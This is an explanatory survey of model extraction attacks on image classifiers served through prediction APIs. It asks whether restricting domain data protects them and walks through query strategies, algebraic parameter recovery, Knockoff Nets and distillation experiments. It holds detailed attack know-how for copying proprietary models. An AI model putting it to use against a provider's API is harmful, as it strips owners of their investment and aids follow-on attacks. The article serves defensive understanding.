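# Does restricting access to domain-specific data protect vision models from extraction?

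## What is model extraction, and how is scarce data supposed to prevent it?

Model extraction, which much of the literature calls model stealing, means building a working copy of a machine-learning model by querying it and training another model on its outputs. The targets are models that owners keep on their own servers and offer through an API, an interface that takes inputs from customers' software and returns predictions, usually for a fee per query. Customers never see the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. A firewall keeps a thief from downloading the files, but Asokan points out in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses* that it doesn't stop a client from collecting the predictions.

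Owners of models trained on rare images, such as medical scans, may hope that this rarity gives them further protection, since an outsider without such images would seem to have nothing useful to send to the model. Under a policy of data restriction, the owner keeps domain data, meaning images from the same distribution as the model's training set, private or scarce and expects extraction to fail without them.

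Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, first showed that extraction works against commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then copied them using only the access an outsider would have. Copying a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) for recognising digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They solved for the model's parameters algebraically. In its basic form, a logistic regression has d + 1 unknown parameters for d input features. Each returned probability gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. Modern image classifiers have millions of parameters, and attackers generally train a copy rather than solve for them. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to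 (No) Good*, counted 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, 47 of them aimed at image classifiers.

### What the attacker sends, sees and trains

Suppose a firm sells access to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. A clinic uploads a photograph of the back of a patient's eye, and the model assigns it one of five grades. This is the victim model. The attacker signs up as a customer, sends a large number of images, and stores each one with the grade it receives. This produces a labelled training set without the attacker having to hire an ophthalmologist. The attacker then trains a neural network, the copy, on this set to reproduce the victim's answers.

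The attacker does not need to know how the firm built its model. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers and found that researchers had tested most of the methods with a copy whose architecture differed from the original's.

APIs differ in how much information they return per query. A hard label is only the top class, such as "moderate". A soft label is the full list of class probabilities, such as 70% moderate, 20% mild, 8% severe and 1% for each of the remaining grades. The soft label gives the attacker more information because it also shows which grades the victim model doesn't clearly separate on this image. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, soft labels produced better copies in every paper that compared the two. An API can also return something in between, such as the top class with its score, or the five most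 probable classes with theirs.

The query budget is the number of images the attacker may send. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) points out that each query may cost money and that a long run of queries may expose the attacker. Published attacks range from fewer than 10,000 queries to well over a million, so a claim that someone "extracted" a model means little without the budget.

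It means little, too, without a measure of success. Two are in common use. Write f for the victim, g for the copy, and take N test images x with true labels y. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = y_i\big), \qquad \text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big),$$

where the symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the equation in the parentheses holds and for 0 if it does not. Accuracy is how often the copy is right. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is how often it gives the victim's answer, right or wrong.

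A copy's agreement with the firm's model can differ from its accuracy. Suppose the firm's model grades 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. A copy that repeats all its answers has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy. Another copy might grade 930 photographs correctly, including 880 that the firm's model also gets right and 50 that it gets wrong. This copy is more accurate, but its agreement is between 88% and 93%, depending on how often the two models make the same mistake on the 50 photographs both get wrong.

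### Why anyone would want a copy

The measure that matters depends on the attacker's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two goals, theft and reconnaissance.

A thief wants to use the service without paying for it. The thief may use the copy of the retinal grader in their own clinics, or base a rival product on it and charge less because someone else paid for the development. The savings include more than the cost of data: Jagielski and colleagues note that searching for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final training run. For either use, the thief needs the copy to be accurate and would rather not reproduce the victim's mistakes.

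Reconnaissance is preparation for another attack. With a copy on their own machine, attackers can inspect every parameter and practice for as long as they like at no charge. They might look for adversarial examples, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the model err, or try to find out whether a particular patient's photograph was in the training set. What they learn applies to the victim model only to the extent that the two models behave alike, including in their mistakes, so the copy's agreement with the victim matters for this purpose.

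Ordinary training cannot produce a copy that agrees perfectly with the victim, whatever data the attacker holds. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Jagielski and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's exact training set and training procedure. The copies still agreed with the victim on only about 93.4% of test images, because training involves random choices that lead to a different model each time. Fixing those choices raised agreement to only 93.7%, and small irregularities in the computing hardware caused the remaining disagreement. Unsuitable query images therefore don't explain all of the disagreement between a copy and its victim.

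Data restriction is mainly a defence against theft, and for theft the test is plain: how well does the copy grade real retinas?

### What images the attacker has

Attackers differ most in what images they can send. At one extreme, a competitor has an archive of retinal photographs much like the firm's own. At the other, an attacker has no photographs and sends computer-generated pictures, which is called data-free extraction. Attackers in between have a proxy dataset, which consists of public images from outside the victim's domain. An attack called Knockoff Nets made proxy datasets well known, and *DiMEx* (2026), a data-free attack, presents data-free extraction as a way to avoid needing one.

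Another case is images of the right subject from the wrong source, such as retinal photographs taken in another country with another make of camera. Researchers call these problem-domain data. The table lists all four levels and the share of the 44 attack papers Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better* that used each. The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers tried several.

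| What the attacker sends | In the retinal example | Share of attack papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain data | Photographs like those in the firm's training set | 33% |
| Problem-domain data | Retinal photographs from other cameras or populations | 18% |
| Proxy dataset | Public pictures of animals, vehicles, furniture | 49% |
| Generated images only | The output of an image generator | 27% |

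Attackers with problem-domain data are the least studied, but they may be the most realistic. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that such attackers are highly plausible, and potentially the most dangerous, because pictures of most subjects are now so easy to gather. In their experiments, they attacked classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They queried the classifiers with images from CIFAR-10 itself, from a related collection called CINIC-10, and from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator.

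The levels are not sharply separated. If a researcher trains the victim on half of a dataset and queries it with the other half, only some papers call the queries domain data. The term "data-free" is used even more loosely. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues apply it whenever the copy is trained on no real images, even if the generator that made the queries was trained on millions of real photographs.

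### The assumption that an attacker without domain data cannot copy the model

Data restriction rests on two assumptions. The first is that if an attacker has no images from the distribution the victim was trained on, a copy trained on the victim's answers to other images will not come close to the victim's accuracy on that distribution, at any query budget the attacker can afford. The budget limit matters because the owner of the retinal grader only needs extraction to cost more than building an honest competitor, not to be impossible.

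The case for this is partly economic. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, divide the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling them and training. In many fields the data make up the larger part. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) estimates, for 64 language models, that producing the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. This estimate covers the human labour of writing the text, which developers mostly did not pay for. Because it concerns text, it is only suggestive evidence about image classifiers. Medical images, however, are also expensive to label. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, a study of detecting diabetic retinal damage, describes experts' time as a tighter constraint than computing power or data. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning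 for Cancer Imaging*, outlining a complex tumour such as a pancreatic cancer by hand can take more than an hour per case.

The other part is the common-sense view that learning to grade retinal disease requires images of retinas. The grades differ in signs such as tiny haemorrhages and leaking vessels, which photographs of cats and lorries don't contain. A copy trained on such photographs, each labelled only "mild" or "severe" by the original model, would seem unlikely to learn anything about retinal disease.

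Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, put the two parts together. The attacks of that time needed query images similar to the victim's training data, they wrote, and this ruled out the models most worth stealing, since a model's value often comes from data that nobody else has. For a demanding task, they suggested, gathering a good enough set of query images might cost nearly as much as training from scratch. If so, theft would be pointless as well as difficult. (They went on to propose an attack that needs no real images.)

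This is a serious argument, but the cost figures support it less than they appear to. Much of the expense in medical imaging is labelling, and the API supplies labels. *On the construction of a large-scale database of AI-assisted annotating lung ventilation-perfusion* reports that specialists spent about 82.5 hours annotating 1,500 studies. An attacker who had the same scans without annotations could use a victim model to label them instead. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labelling CIFAR-10 costs $2,000 to $2,400 and collecting the images costs almost nothing, because anyone can take such pictures from the internet. Restricting data can therefore protect a model only where the images themselves are hard to obtain, and keeping the firm's own training set private is not enough if similar images are available elsewhere.

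Attackers often do have data from the model's domain. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker lacks natural data, given public datasets, search engines and commercial data vendors. Jagielski and colleagues argue that someone who wants to steal a classifier for their own use presumably has images to classify. For example, a chain of eye clinics that wants to copy the retinal grader to avoid paying for it already has thousands of retinal photographs.

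These objections deny only that attackers lack domain data, but other work disputes the assumption itself. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, write that successful attacks with proxy datasets challenge the idea that restricting domain data keeps a vision model secure. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise reports that copies recovered meaningful parts of a victim's behaviour even when the attacker's data differed markedly from the victim's.

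### The assumption that an attacker's queries look different

The other assumption behind data restriction is that an attacker's queries will look different from those of customers. Clinics send the grader retinal images, and an attacker who has none must send other images. These are out-of-distribution queries, meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. Even if such queries can extract a model, the provider may still hope to detect them with a filter for unusual queries, which could refuse them or return false answers.

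*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) builds a defence on this idea. If a query resembles the training data, the system treats the user as a customer and returns the model's actual prediction. If it doesn't, as when someone sends pictures of cats to a classifier of dog breeds, the system treats the user as malicious and returns a wrong prediction. The paper justifies this by observing that all existing attacks used out-of-distribution queries, which was true in 2019 but need not be true of later attacks.

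*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026), which protects models of graphs instead of images, still assumes that attack queries are likely to be out-of-distribution. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that this assumption appeals to providers because an API reveals only inputs and outputs and companies keep their training data confidential, so an attacker should be unable to imitate that data. But they consider the assumption increasingly unreliable, because many current models learned from broad public data and an attacker may have much of the same material.

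Defences of this kind also typically assume that honest users' queries strictly follow the training distribution, according to *D-ADD* (2025). But a clinic may buy a new camera, upload a blurred picture, or serve patients of an age group that the firm's training set hardly covered. A filter strict enough to stop extraction might then give real patients false grades.

Such a filter also cannot make up for domain data that have leaked or were never scarce. At best, it works only against attackers who have to send images of something other than retinas. The chain of eye clinics with its own archive could send real retinal images, so its queries would look like any other customer's.

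## How can images from outside the domain reveal what a model has learned?

An attacker without domain data has to work out how the victim treats images that the attacker cannot send. For some simple models this can be done exactly. The clearest case is a linear softmax classifier. It takes d input features, written as a vector x, and computes a score w_i·x + b_i for each class i, where the weights w_i and the offset b_i are the numbers it learned in training. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

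$$p_i = \frac{e^{\,w_i\cdot x+b_i}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_k\cdot x+b_k}}$$

Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i-w_j)\cdot x + (b_i-b_j)$$

The attacker can calculate the left side from the soft label and already knows x. As with logistic regression, d + 1 queries are enough to find the d entries of w_i − w_j and the number b_i − b_j, if the queries are in general position, meaning that no query's equation follows from the others. (With two features, the three queries must not lie on one line.) The queries do not have to resemble the training data, because the equation holds for every x. The same queries work for every pair of classes, because each soft label contains all the probabilities.

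Suppose a model has two features and two classes, A and B, and that both features lie between 0 and 1 in all of its training images. Its rule is log(p_A/p_B) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the rule sends three inputs from far outside that range:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | p_A returned | log(p_A/p_B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (5, 10) | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| (6, 10) | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| (5, 11) | 0.182 | −1.5 |

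Between the first and second queries, x₁ rises by 1 and the log ratio rises by 2, so the first weight is 2. Between the first and third, x₂ rises by 1 and the log ratio falls by 1, so the second weight is −1. Substituting these weights into the first row gives an offset of −0.5. The attacker can now classify an image from the domain, say one at (0.6, 0.3). Its log ratio is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the copy gives class A a probability of about 60%, exactly as the victim does.

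In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models by querying them with random inputs. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on all the test data and on points drawn at random from the whole input space. Random inputs also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

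### What the queries leave open

Now suppose that every query has the same second feature, for example (5, 10), (6, 10) and (7, 10). The log ratios are −0.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the attacker again finds that the first weight is 2. But the attacker learns only that 10v + c = −10.5, where v is the second weight and c is the offset. The true values, v = −1 and c = −0.5, satisfy this equation, but so do v = 0 and c = −10.5, and more queries with x₂ = 10 would not rule out either pair. If the attacker uses the second pair, the copy gives the image at (0.6, 0.3) a log ratio of −9.3 and assigns it to class B with near certainty.

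In general, queries cannot determine the component of w_i − w_j along any direction in which the queries never vary. This harms the copy only if domain images do vary in that direction. In the retinal example, the second feature might measure tiny haemorrhages. If it takes the same value in every picture of a cat or a lorry, those pictures cannot show how much weight the victim gives it. Queries therefore need to vary in the directions in which domain images vary, and images from outside the domain may or may not do so.

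How much the attacker learns also depends on how precisely the API reports probabilities. If a query's log ratio were 30, an API that rounds to a few decimals would return a probability of 1, and the attacker would learn only that the log ratio is large.

### When the model follows other rules outside its domain

The linear classifier is easy to copy because a single rule applies everywhere. Shafran and colleagues give an example of what happens when it doesn't. In their example, a model divides the points on a chart into two classes along a boundary. The domain is the middle of the chart, where x runs from 20 to 80. Neither the owner nor the attacker cares how the model classifies points in the outer strips, from 0 to 20 and from 80 to 100. The example has three versions of the model. They all have the same boundary inside the domain, the line y = αx with α = 1, but they differ in the outer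 strips.

In the first version, the same line runs across the whole chart. The attacker has to estimate one parameter, the slope α. Shafran and colleagues count at least two points for this, which can come from anywhere. In the second version, each outer strip has its own line, with a separate slope and intercept, so there are five parameters and the attacker needs at least six points. In the third, each outer strip has two such lines, so there are nine parameters and the attacker needs at least ten points.

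The attacker needs extra points because it does not know where the domain is and so has to trace the entire boundary. An attacker who knew that only the stretch from 20 to 80 mattered could copy any of the three versions with two points placed there. An attacker confined to the outer strips could copy the first version with two points, but no number of points would be enough to copy the other two, because their outer lines do not depend on α.

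Restricting access to data would therefore protect a model like the second or third but not one like the first. Whether it protects a real image classifier depends on which of these models the classifier resembles.

### Why deep networks lie between these cases

Training adjusts a deep network's weights until it classifies domain images well. The same weights determine its answers to all other images, though nobody normally designs those answers. The network's behavior outside the domain is therefore tied more closely to its behavior inside it than in Shafran and colleagues' second and third versions, where the outer lines are independent of the inner one.

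The last layer of such a network is usually a linear softmax classifier like the one above, but its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers instead of raw pixels. Most of the experiments below use ResNet-34, a standard image network with 512 of these features. An attacker who could compute them could determine the last layer from 513 queries in general position, whatever the pictures showed. The pictures would only have to make the features vary in enough different ways. Many features respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which occur in photographs of almost anything, so a varied collection of public images may do this quite well.

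But the attacker can't see the features, so the copy has to learn to approximate them. Some features may also barely vary across public images, like the second feature in the example above. The exact solution for the linear classifier therefore doesn't apply, and how much a copy can learn from unrelated images has to be measured by experiment.

Soft labels help because they give an unrelated image a probability for every class. A classifier of 200 bird species has no class for lorries, and its probabilities must add up to 1, so a picture of a lorry produces 200 probabilities that depend on how closely its features resemble those of each species. These probabilities are useless as a description of the lorry, but they show how the classifier weighs the lorry's features.

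In the linear example, a hard label shows only which side of the boundary a query falls on, not how far away it is. With hard labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model.

### How Knockoff Nets copies a model

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, tested this idea on complex image classifiers. Their attacker does not know the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean. The attacker first picks a large pool of public images, such as the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 categories, then selects queries from the pool and collects the victim's soft labels. The copy starts as a network that somebody has already trained on ImageNet. Further training on the victim's answers then minimises the cross-entropy

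$$L = -\sum_{k} y_k \log \hat{y}_k,$$

where y_k is the victim's probability for class k and ŷ_k is the copy's. For a given image, L is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Every class with a probability above zero contributes to the sum, so the copy learns from the victim's small probabilities as well as from its top answer.

Orekondy and colleagues compared two ways of selecting the queries. Random selection draws them from the pool without replacement. It may use much of the query budget on images that do little to train the copy, such as photos of dogs sent to a bird classifier.

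Adaptive selection uses the victim's answers to decide what to send next. It relies on the pool's own labels, such as "goldfinch" or "tiger", which it arranges in a tree with broad groups above and single categories below. At each step the attacker walks down the tree at random, reaches a category z, and sends a few of its images. The probability of taking a branch depends on a potential H(z), which starts out so that all categories are equally likely. The answers earn a reward r, and the attacker updates the potential:

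$$H_{t+1}(z) = H_t(z) + \alpha\,(r_t-\bar r_t)\,\big(1-\pi_t(z)\big)$$

Here π_t(z) is the current probability of choosing z, r̄_t is the average of recent rewards, and α sets the step size. If a category's reward is above the recent average, the attacker will choose that category more often.

The reward can combine three measures. Certainty is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities, and a large gap suggests that the image is close to what the victim was trained on. Diversity is high when the victim gives more probability to classes than it has recently given them, which stops the attacker from collecting images for only one class. The third measure is the copy's current loss on the image, which is high when the copy does not yet imitate the victim on that image.

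Adaptive selection helped most when the pool contained images from the victim's domain. In one experiment, Orekondy and colleagues mixed the victims' training images into a pool of 2.2 million images. Against a classifier of 200 bird species, random selection reached 68.3% accuracy after 60,000 queries, and adaptive selection reached the same accuracy after 10,000. With ImageNet alone as the pool, adaptive selection raised the final copy's accuracy only from 68.0% to 69.7%. The categories it came to select most often in that attack were mostly birds and other animals, the closest the pool had to the victim's domain.

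### How good the copies were

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* repeated the attack with random selection, using 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each category. The victims included a traffic-sign classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table compares these results with the original ones, which used 60,000 randomly selected ImageNet images. Each entry shows the victim's accuracy on its own test images, then the copy's.

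| Victim's task | Victim's classes also found in ImageNet | Orekondy and colleagues | *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 kinds of object (Caltech) | 42% | 78.8% → 75.4% | 74.6% → 72.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% → 68.0% | 77.2% → 70.9% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% → 66.5% | not tested |
| 43 traffic signs | 0% | not tested | 98.1% → 94.8% |
| 10 animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0% | not tested | 94.6% → 88.2% |

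The losses range from 2.4 to 8.5 percentage points. Both papers also attacked a classifier of retinal images, but those copies recovered a smaller share of the victim's accuracy. Orekondy and colleagues also queried the bird classifier with its own training images, about 6,000 of them. The resulting copy reached 70.3% accuracy, slightly more than the 68.0% from ImageNet, although the ImageNet attack used ten times as many queries.

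The overlap figures understate how similar the queries were to the target domains. Orekondy and colleagues counted a class as shared only if ImageNet had the same category or a narrower one. ImageNet's "hummingbird" therefore didn't count as a match for the three hummingbird species in the bird dataset, though pictures of hummingbirds surely help in copying a bird classifier. By the same count, CIFAR-10 shares no labels with ImageNet, but it consists of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has many images of both. The traffic signs are the table's most convincing case of copying with outside images, and the copy lost only 3.3 points on them.

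A second reservation is that in both papers, the victim and the copy started from weights already trained on ImageNet. The copy therefore had many of the victim's features before it sent any queries, so these results alone cannot show how much it learned from the victim's answers.

The errors of the CIFAR-10 copy fit the account of coverage given above. The copy did worst on horses, with 79% accuracy against the victim's 96%, and on deer, with 84% against 95%. The victim had classified few of the ImageNet images as horses or deer, so the copy had few examples near those classes.

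The attack also needs an API that returns a prediction for every image. Orekondy and colleagues copied a commercial service that describes faces with about $30 worth of queries, and their copies reached 76% to 82% of its accuracy. But the service returned predictions only for faces it found in a picture, so they had to use two collections of face images, which is much closer to having domain data.

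Knockoff Nets is still a standard attack in research. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses the adaptive version, which rewards high loss, but draws the attacker's queries from the same datasets as the victims' training images. A successful "Knockoff Nets" attack in a recent paper is therefore not necessarily evidence about images from outside the domain.

### Learning a class without any pictures of it

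If unrelated images carry information about every class, a copy should be able to recognise things that never appeared in its queries. One of the Caltech classes is the cartoon character Homer Simpson, who is not an ImageNet category, but the victim gave one ImageNet picture an 81% probability of being Homer Simpson, 7% of being a refrigerator and 1% of being stained glass. Orekondy and colleagues report in a short version of their paper that, after training on answers like this, the copy recognised 92% of the real Homer Simpson pictures.

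*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (Zhang, Fang and Shi, 2021) tested the same thing under tighter control. The victim model sorted Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures into ten classes. The attacker queried it with the dataset's training images but left out every picture of certain classes. In a stricter version, the attacker also left out any picture that the victim rated more than 10% likely to belong to a missing class. If ankle boots were missing, for example, this removed any sneaker that the victim rated more than 10% likely to be an ankle boot. The table shows the copy's accuracy on test pictures from the missing classes.

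| Classes missing from the queries | Missing classes recognised | Stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ankle boots | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Ankle boots and trousers | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| Ankle boots, trousers and T-shirts | 90.6% | 75.5% |
| All except shirts and bags | 68.7% | 16.9% |

In the first row of the stricter version, the copy learned to recognise ankle boots from pictures to which the victim assigned at most a 10% probability of "ankle boot". Zhang and colleagues attribute this to soft labels, since the copy can learn from how that probability varies between pictures even while it stays low. They ran most of their experiments without pretrained weights, so a shared starting point is a less likely explanation here than in the Knockoff Nets results.

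The last row shows when this fails. An attacker who sends only shirts and bags still gets a copy that recognises more than two thirds of the other clothing, but the copy loses most of this ability if the attacker also leaves out the images for which the victim gave ambiguous predictions. Some of the loss may come from the smaller number of queries, since the two classes supply only about 12,000 of the 60,000 training images.

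Leaving out a class is also less restrictive than having no domain data, because the remaining queries are still pictures of clothing from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried querying with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The copy classified 66.7% of the clothing images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and the clothing classifiers they trained as victims elsewhere in the paper scored between 88% and 91%. So querying with digits revealed much of what the victim had learned about clothes, though far from all of it. The digits were also a fairly convenient substitute, because they are small greyscale images the same size as the clothing images.

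Some collections of unrelated images work even less well. When *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* used retinal photographs as queries against its other four victim models, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. Retinal photographs look much alike, so many of the features that matter for birds or traffic signs probably vary little across them. ImageNet's advantage is its variety. Orekondy and colleagues obtained similar copies when they replaced it with OpenImages, another large and varied collection, and concluded that any large, diverse set of images would work.

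## How much accuracy does the attacker lose when the query images do not match the domain?

The copies of the object, bird, scene and traffic-sign classifiers lost between 2.4 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy when the attacker used ImageNet queries. But ImageNet is unusually varied, and an attacker may have a worse collection of images. To measure how the loss depends on the query images, Truong and colleagues changed only those images and kept the rest of the attack fixed. They attacked two victim models, one that classified CIFAR-10 images and one that read single digits from SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. The attacker received soft labels and could send at most 50,000 distinct images from any one collection. The table shows the accuracy of the best copy from each collection.

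| Query images | CIFAR-10 victim (95.5%) | House-number victim (96.2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 other classes) | 93.5% | not tested |
| House numbers | 66.6% | 96.3% |
| House numbers, five of the ten digits only | not tested | 96.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 37.2% | 89.5% |
| Random noise | 10.0% | 84.1% |

When the victim model is trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker loses as little as 2 points of accuracy by querying with CIFAR-100 images. With noise, the attacker's copy is only 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The house-number model is far easier to copy, and querying it with noise alone produces a copy within about 12 points of its accuracy.

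An attacker can copy a house-number classifier almost perfectly by querying it with CIFAR-10 pictures, but a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier made with house-number pictures is 29 points less accurate than the original. The distance between the two datasets is the same in both cases, so distance alone can't explain the difference. Truong and colleagues attribute it to task difficulty, since reading digits requires simpler features than telling cats from dogs. They conclude that query images must resemble the domain when the task is complex. But the difference could also arise because CIFAR-10 pictures are much more varied than pictures of house numbers, and an experiment with only two victim models can't separate the two explanations.

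### Blending domain images with other images

To vary the mismatch more smoothly, Truong and colleagues also blended images from the victim's domain with images from another collection:

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \lambda\,x_s$$

Here x_t is a CIFAR-10 image, x_s is a house number or a handwritten digit, and λ runs from 0 to 1. Each pixel of the query is a weighted average of the two, so at λ = 0.5 a frog and a house number are superimposed with equal weight. The copy's accuracy falls as λ rises, from 95.2% with CIFAR-10 images alone to 66.6% or 37.2% with the other images alone. These endpoints correspond to the unblended query sets in the table.

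The curve supports the claim that mismatch itself reduces accuracy, but it can't be used to predict the loss for a real image collection. Real collections don't consist of half-transparent images, and λ = 0.5 may not mean the same amount of mismatch for handwritten digits as for house numbers.

There is a general bound on how much mismatch can cost. Suppose that the victim f and the copy g are both L-Lipschitz, which means that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld. The gap between their outputs then changes by at most 2Ld. Let Q be the distribution of the queries and P that of the domain images, and let W₁(P, Q) be the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move images to turn one distribution into the other. Then

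$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\,|f-g| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\,|f-g| + 2L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

The first term on the right is the gap that remains on the queries after training, and the second is the most that the mismatch can add. Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for data-free extraction, but the argument works for any query set. The bound is only an upper limit, so the loss can be small even when the distance is large, which is how noise can still do well against the house-number classifier.

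### Why food pictures can work better than aircraft pictures

*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) makes a broader comparison. Knowledge distillation trains a small model on the answers of a large one, usually to save computing power. The procedure is the same as extraction, except that the person running it normally has full access to the large model. In the paper's main experiments, the large model, which corresponds to the victim, was a ResNet-50. The copies below are ResNet-18 networks trained from random weights on at most 50,000 images. "Shader images" are abstract patterns drawn by 1,089 short graphics programs.

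| Query images | CIFAR-10 (95.5%) | Satellite images (97.8%) | Pet breeds (91.4%) | Aircraft models (91.3%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The victim's own training images | 96.0% | 98.6% | 86.8% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet without the shared classes | 94.7% | 98.6% | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| Food photographs | 93.2% | 97.6% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| Shader images | 94.0% | 98.5% | 72.6% | 69.2% |
| Aircraft photographs | 11.4% | 59.0% | 6.5% | 89.6% |
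| Noise | 69.2% | 54.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |

Aeroplanes are one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and food is not. Yet food photographs produced a copy within about 2 points of the CIFAR-10 victim, while aircraft photographs produced one barely better than guessing. The victim put nearly all the aircraft photographs into very few classes, so its answers carried little information about the others. Frank and Davis measure this with the relative entropy of the victim's top answers,

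$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i}{\log C},$$

where C is the number of classes and p_i is the share of queries that the victim assigns to class i. The value is 1 if the queries fall equally into all classes and 0 if they all fall into one. Against the CIFAR-10 victim it was 0.94 for shader images, 0.71 for food and 0.12 for aircraft.

Frank and Davis then altered the aircraft photographs slightly to push them across the victim's class boundaries, and the copy's accuracy rose from 11.4% to 88.1%. They had direct access to the victim, so an attacker limited to an API could not easily do the same. But the result suggests that the unaltered photographs had failed mainly because they drew too few different answers from the victim.

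Uneven coverage also explains why the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* did badly on horses and deer but lost only 2 points on automobiles. The paper suggests that an attacker could add images for the classes that come up too rarely. The paper's retinal photographs, which failed as queries against the other four victim models, were an extreme case of a narrow query set.

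Even when the task is easy, the attacker needs query images that the victim model assigns to all the classes. Frank and Davis trained a very small victim network to read handwritten digits and queried it with CIFAR-10 pictures. The victim assigned these pictures to only some of the digits, and the copy reached 38.8% accuracy. With shader images, which the victim spread over all ten digits, the copy reached 92.9%.

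### Harder tasks and tighter budgets

Even when the queries are well spread, the copy loses more accuracy if the victim has to make finer distinctions. With shader images, the copy fell 1.5 points short of the victim on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10, 4 points short on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and 9 points short on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The number of classes explains only part of the loss, which was larger still for 37 breeds of cats and dogs (19 points) and 100 models of aircraft (22 points). Similar aircraft differ in small, specific ways, and abstract patterns are unlikely to vary in those ways.

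A small loss from mismatched images can also depend on a very large query budget. In these experiments, the copies trained for 400 rounds, and in each round the program cropped, distorted or mixed the images afresh and obtained the victim's answers to the altered versions. With 50,000 images, that is 20 million answers, and an API customer would have to request each one. When Frank and Davis left the images unaltered, so that 50,000 stored answers were enough, shader images gave a copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier only 31.8% accuracy, while the victim's own training images still gave 87.3%. The gap between suitable and unsuitable queries grew from 2 points to more than 55. Part of this increase is not due to the smaller number of answers, since altering images also helps a network generalise.

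The gap also widened when the victim was more capable. Frank and Davis repeated some of the tests with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, that had 98.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Querying it with its own training images produced a copy with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for shader images and 72.6% for food photographs. For pet breeds, the copy from shader images reached only 26.0%, compared with 72.6% when the victim was a ResNet-50. Training three times as long with shader images added more than 7 points on both tasks, so the lower accuracy was partly due to short training. The transformer had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, while its copies started from random weights.

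### When the victim and the copy start from different weights

A copy that starts from the same pretrained weights as its victim already computes many of the same features, so it has less to learn from the queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* removed this advantage by training two smaller victims from scratch. The copies were again ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
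| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Traffic signs, from scratch | 91.5% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 94.6% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 84.5% | 61.4% |

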